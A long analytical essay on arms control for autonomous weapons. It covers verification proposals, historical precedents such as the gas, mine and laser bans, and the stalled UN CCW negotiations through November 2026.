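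This is the most fully worked-out proposal, and it gives an enemy little to exploit while the fighting continues, but it has several weaknesses. A matching code proves that nobody changed the recording later, but not that the recording shows how the target was really chosen. An army could have someone press a button at a console after the software had already chosen the target. Even a genuine recording may show an operator approving whatever the system recommends, as the Patriot crews did. An army could also leave the boxes off some of its drones, whose attacks would then never appear in the random sample.

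Jamming is a more basic problem, because the scheme needs a working link and armies want autonomy largely so that weapons can keep working when the link fails. An operator could choose a target before losing contact, and the order would still come before the explosion. But for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann suggests sending the drone's data back just beforehand, when jamming is likely to be worst. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, which is less believable for small drones that armies buy by the million than for a large aircraft.

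A stolen database would show when and how often each console had been in action, because the times are stored with the codes. Gubrud and Altmann also claim that the database would contain only gibberish, but that is true only of the codes.

The scheme would not reveal an autonomous mode that an army had prepared but never used. Gubrud and Altmann accept this risk but argue that effective autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. The war in Ukraine weakens that argument, because an army can now test its software in combat, where a trial looks like any other attack.

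*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adapts the idea of a log to weapons that act autonomously. Each registered weapon would carry its rules of engagement and mission plan in a form that software can check, and a log would tie each result to the officer who approved the plan. This would help establish who was responsible, although the officer would have approved a plan rather than a specific target. Some of the checks would also run only after the weapon regained its communications link, so they would never run on a drone that exploded on its target before reconnecting.

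Altmann says that researchers still need to study how states might cheat and that the equipment needs testing. Sealed records might be useful sooner as a confidence-building measure. Even without a treaty, a state accused of an autonomous attack could clear its name by giving the recording to a trusted intermediary.

### Testing and investigation

A body that both sides trusted could test the weapons, for instance by cutting a drone's radio link and seeing whether it attacked a dummy truck. But the drone might behave differently in war, either because the army had changed the software after the test or because the software had detected the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions while they ran.

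Joint testing may be better suited to judging verification methods. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends it for limits on training advanced AI, with a trusted panel that would protect sensitive details and publish its conclusions. The precedent is an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before diplomats wrote those methods into the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley doubts there is that much time to develop methods for AI.

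Even good verification methods would leave governments to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about tolerable risk and, as Daley points out, neither came from an instrument. Opponents of a drone treaty could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the treaty was unverifiable.

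In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) would rely more on investigating suspected attacks. If drones react faster than people can, or hundreds of them adjust to events together, they probably don't each have an operator. Crashed drones offer better evidence. A drone that cannot receive commands must have been operating without an operator. Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous.

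Both signs can mislead. Many piloted drones in Ukraine receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, so a missing radio proves little by itself. A weapon that homes in on radar signals, as the Harop can, may not need an AI chip. An army could also add a two-second delay to make its drones look human-controlled, though the delay would reduce their advantage. Kallenborn acknowledges that encryption and self-destruct devices may defeat investigators.

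Investigators have already gathered evidence from Russian drone wreckage in Ukraine without a treaty or Moscow's permission. But such investigations can be inconclusive when a government denies the charge and nobody has the recordings, as with the disputed Kargu-2 attack in Libya.

### What an inspection gives away

Some of what inspectors must learn to check compliance may also help a rival defeat the inspected state in a war. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating without making the inspected state much easier to defeat, and often no level of inspection does both.

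In a simplified version of their model, suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1, has a 10 percent chance of success, and would be worth 60 if it succeeded. Cheating then brings an average net gain of 5, but it risks the deal, which is worth 10. The cheater loses the deal if the programme succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the rival detects the programme first. With a 30 percent chance of detection, the cheater loses the deal 37 percent of the time, an average loss of 3.7, so cheating is worthwhile. With a 50 percent chance, the average loss rises to 5.5, and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

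Inspections might provide the extra 20 percentage points. But if they also showed the rival where to strike, the rival might do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the state facing inspection would refuse it.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

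In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It settled for monitoring a single missile plant, using equipment that could identify a banned missile without exposing the technical details of a permitted one.

A drone's software is hard to inspect without exposing military secrets. The code that shows whether a person must approve an attack may be stored alongside the code for recognising targets and resisting jamming, and an enemy who read it could learn how to fool the weapon. The main advantage of sealed records is that they avoid most of this risk. Daley warns that AI could also worsen the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because software that detects cheating can extract other secrets from the same data.

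### When agreements work without inspectors

States often sign agreements that nobody can formally check. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues regard unchecked agreements as fragile. Their count does not include how many of the unchecked agreements were kept, so it is evidence that governments will accept such agreements but not that they work.

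Some arms agreements have clearly worked without formal verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which also lacks formal verification.

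Coe and Vaynman's model explains the difference. An agreement can work without inspectors if the temptation to cheat is small relative to each side's ability to detect cheating on its own. In the example above, if the weapon were worth 20 instead of 60, the average gain from cheating would be only 1, and a 30 percent chance of detection would be more than enough. Blinding lasers offered armies little and battleships were hard to hide, whereas germ weapons were easy to hide and Soviet leaders thought them worth having.

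States must also be able to respond once they discover a violation. Scharre and Lamberth consider formal verification less important than the ability to observe, by whatever means, what a competitor is doing. Their later article cites a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The threat of retaliation can restrain both sides, but only if each can tell when the other has broken the rules.

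By these standards, a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launch could survive without inspectors, because a country would gain so little by cheating. Rules on how armed uncrewed boats behave near other ships could too, because crews can see when a boat comes too close. A ban on autonomous attacks against people meets the standards only in part. Jamming can cut off remote control, which makes cheating tempting, but widespread use would leave wreckage, witnesses and recordings.

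A ban on using autonomous weapons is easier to check than a ban on having them. But it would leave armies free to keep piloted drones that they could convert to autonomous operation overnight, so it would offer the least protection at the start of a war.

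## Do other weapons offer better precedents than nuclear weapons?

When the Second World War began, the major European powers had promised not to use poison gas, though they kept or soon built up large stocks of it. They then fought for almost six years and hardly used it against each other's armies. The gas ban may be a better guide than any missile treaty, because a ban on using autonomous weapons would also leave armies with the means to break it.

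### What sets autonomous weapons apart

Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, name three differences between AI and nuclear technology: companies lead AI's development, it is digital and so hard to count, and it advances too fast for lengthy negotiations. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, conclude that the differences matter more than the similarities. Both articles are about AI in general, and some of the differences matter much less for weapons that armies buy.

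The low cost of drones is the strongest reason to doubt the nuclear parallel. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's success to the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb, but they find that the spread of uncrewed aircraft has seriously challenged the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement to restrict exports of missiles and large drones.

Because the parts are cheap, there are also many makers. The United States and the Soviet Union could settle most Cold War limits between themselves, but a treaty between any two governments today would leave out dozens of countries with armed drones. SALT therefore can't be copied, but a treaty with many members is still possible, and so is a narrower agreement between two navies whose ships regularly meet at sea.

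Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so any use now would break a very strong taboo. Eoin McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs suggests in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments could attach a similar stigma to dangerous uses of AI. With autonomous weapons they would be starting late, because armies have used mines for more than a century and drones that choose their own targets may already be killing people in Ukraine. Armies also learn how useful a weapon is by using it regularly. These differences weaken the nuclear parallel considerably, though the ban on gas took hold only after armies had used it for years.

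The role of private companies matters less, because a government can decline to buy autonomous weapons or forbid their export even when companies develop the AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Eoin McNamara writes that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments had.

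A technology's civilian uses can make its spread hard to control without ruling out a ban on particular military uses. A nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade material, so inspectors can check for that material. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no comparable dividing line between civilian and military use. Trying to stop the spread of software that recognises trucks is therefore probably hopeless, but banning a particular use of it may not be. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical when Germany first used it as a weapon, and states later banned chemical weapons without giving up chlorine. Scharre and Lamberth also find that early rules on submarines and aircraft failed because of how navies and air forces fought, rather than because the technology had civilian uses.

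Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has had no comparable disaster. But nuclear controls did not follow quickly. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all nuclear weapons under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. The first treaty to limit nuclear testing came 17 years later. Governments have also banned blinding lasers and landmines without a single great disaster to prompt them.

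AI does not always move too fast for diplomacy. Governments signed the landmine treaty 14 months after Canada challenged them to write one, although campaigners had already worked toward a ban for several years. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* treats the difficulty of judging a rival's progress as a limit of the nuclear analogy, but one of its examples of that difficulty is Sputnik, which comes from the Cold War missile race.

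### Why gas stayed in storage

The first modern ban on gas failed. In 1899 European governments banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. The gas injured or killed about 6,000 French troops. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles, and Britain retaliated with gas a few months later. Gas killed about 90,000 people during the war, less than 1 percent of the war's deaths.

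The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but let states keep it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the promise would lapse if an enemy broke it, and the United States and Japan had signed but not ratified the protocol when the Second World War began. Even so, armies mostly refrained from using gas on the battlefield. Japan used it against China, which had no gas of its own. Germany murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers, but it did not use gas against armies that could retaliate with it.

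Thomas Schelling argued that "no gas" is a line both sides can recognise without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Scharre and Lamberth add that by 1939 governments knew gas would make the war more horrible without winning it. Commanders could also keep gas in central stores, so a junior officer was unlikely to start a gas war by mistake.

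### Rules for submarines and bombers

Under the customary law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and make sure the crew was safe. A cruiser could do this easily, but a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

German submarines mostly obeyed the rule at the start of the First World War. Britain, meanwhile, armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany began sinking ships without warning in 1915, held back for periods after American protests, and gave up all limits in 1917. The naval powers wrote the same rule into treaties in 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered his submarines to follow it in September 1939 but allowed exceptions within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

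Restraint in bombing cities lasted slightly longer. When war broke out in 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, on the grounds that the city had defences, and Poland could do little to retaliate. Britain and Germany were more careful with each other. But they allowed attacks on military targets, many of which were in or near cities, and their bombers were very inaccurate.

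On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and the Blitz followed. Each government believed it was retaliating. A rule that allowed autonomous attacks on vehicles but not on people could collapse after a similar mistake, if a drone mistook a bus for an armoured carrier and the other side assumed the attack was deliberate.

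### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the clearest success. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but allows weaker ones that dazzle them temporarily, so armies gave up very little. The protocol shows that governments can ban a weapon before anyone fields it, but no army has yet wanted such a laser badly enough to test the ban.

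Landmines are a closer precedent, since a mine is an autonomous weapon. A 1980 protocol allowed armies to use mines if they took precautions such as fencing and marking minefields near civilians. Many ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were an estimated 110 million mines in 68 countries. Only 14 states supported a full ban at a UN conference in 1995. Campaigners and sympathetic governments then wrote a treaty banning mines outside the UN talks, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. States had destroyed more than 53 million mines by 2022.

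The Ottawa treaty already contains a rule about human control. It bans mines that are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, but allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The American Claymore mine can work either way, so the treaty allows it when a soldier fires it but not when it is rigged with a tripwire.

The 2008 ban on cluster munitions treats a weapon's ability to find its own target partly as a safety feature. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode and kill civilians later. The treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten heavy submunitions if each can "detect and engage a single target object" and disable itself when it fails. Australia insisted on wording that let it keep an artillery shell with two anti-tank submunitions. Militaries make the same safety argument for autonomous weapons today.

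| Rule | Who accepted it | What happened in war |
|---|---|---|
| No use of gas (1925) | Most major powers; the United States and Japan did not ratify until the 1970s | Mostly held between the major powers in 1939–45; later broken in the Iran-Iraq war and Syria |
| Warn merchant ships before sinking them (1930, 1936) | The main naval powers | Collapsed soon after war began |
| Do not bomb civilians (1939 promises) | Britain, France and Germany | Collapsed within a year |
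| No blinding lasers (1995) | More than 100 states, including the United States, Russia and China | No army is known to have fielded one |
| No anti-personnel mines (1997) | 162 states remain; the United States, Russia and China never joined | Five states near Russia have left; Ukraine uses mines while still a member |
| No cluster munitions (2008) | 123 states by 2022, including some that had only signed; not the United States, Russia or China | No member had used them by 2022; Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have |

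### Leaving the mine ban

Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). A withdrawal takes effect after six months, so all five had left by late February 2026. Overton (2026), writing for a campaign group, warns in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* that the purchase would put civilians at risk.

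The treaty does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. It does not allow suspension either, but Ukraine has told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that monitors have found Ukraine using mines, and that Russia has used them on a large scale throughout its invasion. The United States broke its 32-year moratorium on exporting mines by sending some to Ukraine in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor (2025).

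Leaving the treaty seems to have done little harm to the five countries' relations with their allies. Canada hosted the treaty's signing and leads a NATO force in Latvia. Delval and Rogers (2026) note in *Legality and Reality* that Canada expressed regret at the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia.

Five countries have left a treaty that has more than 160 members, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. But the five are among the countries most likely to need mines. They had given up a weapon that their most dangerous neighbour kept, so their membership did nothing to restrain Russia. If they joined a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, they would be in the same position again.

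### Do simple bans last longer?

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have usually lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the simplest bans mostly covered weapons that armies did not value much. Gas had not decided the First World War, but it seemed that submarines and bombers might decide the next one. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a clear rule from the effect of a weapon's low military value. Mines offer the best test, since governments tried both approaches on them. The complete ban did much better than the rules of 1980, but it failed where a country felt it needed mines for its defence.

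Fear of retaliation, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the main source of restraint, helps explain why gas has been used mainly against people who had none of their own, as Bashar al-Assad did in Syria. But a threat to respond in kind works only if both sides would be worse off if both used the weapon. Russia and Ukraine can each answer autonomous attacks in kind, yet this does not seem to have restrained either of them, probably because each expects to lose more from having its drones jammed than from facing additional autonomous ones.

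### Is human control a simple line?

Schelling thought that the most powerful limits were "qualitative and not a matter of degree". Human control is a matter of degree in practice, even though "no attack without human control" appears to draw a clear line between attacks that a person ordered and attacks that nobody did. Approval can range from picking out a single truck to clearing attacks across a whole area for a day, and an enemy usually cannot tell which happened. A drone that complies with the rule could also break it later the same day, after jamming cuts its link to the operator.

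That makes it a rule about how armies use a weapon, uncomfortably close to the one for submarines. A submarine had to surface to comply, which took away its main advantage, and a drone would have to keep its radio link, which jamming can cut and which may reveal the operator's location.

The Ottawa treaty offers some reason for optimism because it made human control the dividing line for anti-personnel mines, and most of the world still accepts it. But giving up the tripwire was easier than giving up a drone's ability to keep attacking when its communications are jammed would be, because a soldier watching a road can still fire a Claymore by wire.

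Careful drafting could help. The mine and cluster treaties both commit states "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, and put the exceptions in the definition, where few people notice them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include the same commitment and define the weapons to exclude ships' guns that shoot down missiles. Scharre and Lamberth argue that detailed definitions suit existing weapons, because governments are bad at predicting how new ones will develop. For new weapons, they prefer a test of intent, such as the one in the laser protocol.

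The working definition that governments agreed in September 2026 depends instead on what a weapon can do. This is probably better for drones, because an army could always say that it had designed an autonomous mode for some other purpose. But the definition would also cover many weapons that armies already own, and the laser ban succeeded partly because it covered almost no existing weapons.

### The case for keeping the nuclear comparison

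Kissinger and Allison accept that AI and nuclear weapons differ greatly and warn against treating history as a cookbook, but they still call the lessons of the nuclear age the "best guidance available". *National Insecurity of AI* (Allison, 2024) describes nuclear weapons as the most recent comparable case of people trying to manage a technology that could kill millions.

The nuclear precedent is stronger than it appears from the list of differences. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine or cluster bans, so those treaties offer little evidence about how to restrain the countries that worry people most. The gas ban did restrain bitter enemies, but mainly through deterrence, which is also the central idea of nuclear strategy. The Cold War provides by far the fullest record of hostile great powers limiting themselves, including what each side wanted, how they checked on each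 other and where the agreements failed.

Some of the proposed alternatives also come from the Cold War rivalry that produced the missile treaties. Klyman and Piliero recommend the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as models because they restrict what states do with a technology instead of trying to contain it.

Eoin McNamara recommends another Cold War idea, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one state takes a modest step on its own and invites its rival to match it. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. Neither waited for a treaty. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to start something similar with AI, because it cares less about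 military advantage than the United States, China or Russia. But the EU has no drone fleet of its own to restrain, which is a drawback when the aim is to limit autonomous weapons.

The nuclear comparison fits best where automation affects nuclear forces, as with software that could order a launch or drones that follow missile submarines. Each nuclear-armed state is safer if its rivals' systems are reliable. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. These are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Armies had no similar reason to help their enemies build safer landmines.

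## Why have UN talks not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, about five times as long as the superpowers took to negotiate SALT I. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting a document, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The convention works by consensus, so Russia and the United States could block the treaty negotiations that most members wanted. Why they objected is a separate question, as is whether they would respect a treaty that other countries wrote without them.

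### From expert meetings to a deadline

CCW members decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and held one each year from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to every member, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which affirmed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles were not binding and did not settle how much control a person must have.

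At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, the Red Cross and campaigners pressed for treaty negotiations. Members agreed only to keep talking, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed to governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Their *Joint call by the UN Secretary General and the President of the International Committee of the Red Cross* argued that without one, states could disagree about how general rules apply to these weapons. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations, but the original appeal set it as the deadline for concluding a treaty. By 2026, the appeal's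 supporters were struggling to start negotiations.

The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has backed action by large majorities, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In its disarmament committee, 164 countries voted for the first resolution in 2023, 161 for another in 2024 and 156 for a third in 2025. On 29 October 2026, 163 voted in favour, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Russia voted against the first three resolutions. The United States supported the first two but opposed the 2025 resolution, which asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

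The CCW moved more cautiously. In November 2023, according to the UN, its members gave the expert group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group met for ten days a year. The CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes because delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

Even so, the number of states calling for treaty negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined the call, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

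### What survived in the draft

*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that on 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's mandate, diplomats doubted that the group would agree on anything because the United States and Russia were opposed. Both countries then joined the consensus. Delegates discussed the result at a preparatory meeting the following week (automatic transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

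The text contains the working definition of autonomous weapons and affirms that existing law applies, that complying with it requires control and human judgment, and that people remain accountable. The Italian delegate noted that people can exercise this control "directly or indirectly", which would probably allow an officer to approve a mission without approving each target.

To get agreement, the group dropped language from earlier drafts requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. It also dropped language on legal reviews after a weapon is modified. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that people must authorise major changes to a weapon's targets. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

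These cuts weaken one of the main arguments for autonomous weapons. Russia told the meeting that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. That may be true of a drone that reliably hits a military truck and nothing else, but governments would need evidence that it is that reliable.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of new rules want a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of all others. The ICRC (2024) has proposed prohibiting weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons designed or used to attack people. It would require human supervision of the others and limit the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the situations in which armies may use them.

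A drone that attacked anyone carrying a rifle would be illegal under these rules. A navy could keep using Phalanx guns to shoot down missiles, as long as an operator could stop the guns. A Harop homing in on a radar site would probably also be legal, but the army using it might have to confine it to a small area for a short time and keep it away from civilians.

A weaker version would prohibit only weapons that cannot comply with the existing laws of war. It would change much less, since using such weapons is already illegal. The September text is closer to this version, and delegates disagreed about whether it had two tiers. The French delegate found "clear prohibitions" in it, Cuba said the two-tier approach was missing, and Brazil said the group had diluted the prohibitions. The Red Cross regretted that the text no longer included the bans it wanted on unpredictable and anti-personnel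 weapons.

### Why governments disagree

At the September meeting, the United States praised the agreed text and said the group "simply needs more time" to work out how existing law applies. It suggested several more years of work, with smaller groups for technical questions. It also wanted governments to voluntarily tell one another how they follow the law, which it called a confidence-building measure. Jurist reports that in November the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions.

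American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new types before development and again before deployment. In June 2026 the president ordered an update to the directive by the end of September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The United States can rewrite the directive at any time, and a treaty would take away some of that freedom. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

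Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions because it considered existing law sufficient. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. A rival would learn little from a state's promise to keep human control, because the term can mean very different things in practice.

India, which faces two nuclear-armed rivals, said countries "inhabit different security realities" and governments should avoid stigmatising new technology. It wanted more time for discussion and no parallel set of rules elsewhere. Israel, which makes the Harop, stressed that the agreed text did not prejudge what kind of document would follow, and said it was ready for more talks in the CCW.

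China's position is less clear. It told the meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In a 2022 working paper, it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but a weapon had to meet several conditions at once to count, including that nobody could switch it off once started, that it killed indiscriminately and that it could learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support that ban without giving up much.

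Austria was among the most impatient supporters of a treaty. It argued that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues" and warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Mexico and Ireland also said the time for discussion was over, and Ireland pointed out that armies were increasingly using these weapons in battle.

The Red Cross bases its case on what the person launching the weapon can know. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) warns that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". In September, the Red Cross delegate insisted that the expert group's mandate was over and that negotiations should begin. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants these negotiations and especially emphasizes a ban on weapons that target people.

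Singapore took a middle position. It hoped for binding rules eventually but said that a treaty without the states that have the most advanced autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective". This is a serious objection, although those states could use it to postpone a treaty indefinitely.

### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol (a treaty attached to the CCW) that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, Løvold reports. Both plans would have committed governments to drafting a protocol.

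The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc, citing Politico and NPR, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates met informally to get around Russia's veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Russia and the United States resisted binding rules, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel did too. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. But Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

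Negotiators announced a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The decision asks countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

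The new mandate is stronger than the one from 2023 because the group must now write an instrument, not just list elements for one. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding one. But that committee's mandate called for a convention from the start, while the CCW decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so opponents of a treaty have committed themselves to very little.

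A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Thöni is right that the negotiating group has a clearer task than before, but it also missed the 2026 deadline.

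### Two superpowers and 128 parties

During the Cold War, the superpowers bargained over weapons that each already feared, and in SALT I each gave the other something it wanted. Most countries pressing for a treaty on autonomous weapons have little to trade. Panama, one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations, has no army. If Russia agreed to a ban, it would give up weapons it could use in its war against Ukraine and gain nothing from Panama in return.

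Consensus also becomes harder with more parties. If two governments are each 99 percent likely to accept a text, and decide independently, there is a 98 percent chance that both will accept it. With 128 governments, the chance that all accept falls to about 28 percent. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because governments influence one another and a small country rarely blocks an agreement alone. In Geneva, the main obstacle was a few military powers, any one of which could have blocked an agreement.

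The expert group also had much less time to negotiate than the superpowers did. It met for 30 days in three years, while a single round of the talks that Sokov described could last longer.

The Cold War superpowers often settled the main terms of treaties with many members between themselves first. In August 1967, they gave an 18-nation committee in Geneva identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries won changes to the text, but both superpowers already wanted a treaty based on it. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have no draft with similar support from the major military powers.

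CCW members have adopted binding rules by consensus, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded weapons. The major powers could accept both with little effect on their military power. Treaties are therefore possible under a consensus rule, but very unlikely when a powerful member wants the weapon.

### Staying in the CCW

Governments could spend the next two years working on the instrument they have just agreed to develop. This would keep the main military powers in the talks. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. The September definition gives negotiators a common starting point, though it may not survive detailed drafting.

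Scharre and Lamberth found that clear rules matter more than legal status. If so, a voluntary framework would be more useful than many campaigners think. But delegates reached consensus in September partly by removing detail. A voluntary text that limited where and for how long armies could use autonomous weapons might change how they behave, but one that only repeated the need for human judgment probably would not.

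Russia could also refuse a binding protocol again in 2028. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol. A majority is 65, and by August 2026, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Some of them might not vote for a conference over American and Russian objections. Article 8 also requires members to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so Russia could block the protocol even if it failed to stop the conference.

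### Leaving the CCW

Countries that want a treaty could write one outside the UN talks, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. After the talks failed in 2021, UNA-UK, a British campaign group, saw conditions similar to those that preceded these earlier treaties. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote. When India blocked consensus on a complete nuclear test ban in 1996, supporters took the text to the assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The test ban has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including India and the United States, have refused.

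A strict treaty without the main military powers could achieve more or less than a weak text that includes them, depending partly on who owns the weapons. In a hypothetical example, a consensus text that Russia and the United States can accept rates 2 out of 10 for strictness and covers every autonomous weapon, while a separate treaty rates 8 but covers only its members' weapons. If restraint is measured as strictness multiplied by the share of weapons covered, the separate treaty restrains more if its members own over a quarter of the world's autonomous weapons. If they own a tenth, it scores 0.8, compared with 2 for the consensus text.

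A treaty could also affect countries that don't join, by stopping arms companies in member countries from exporting the banned weapons and perhaps by making the weapons more embarrassing to use. But the countries that most need to restrain Russia would gain little from the treaty, and those closest to Russia might not join. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states recently left the landmine treaty for much the same reason.

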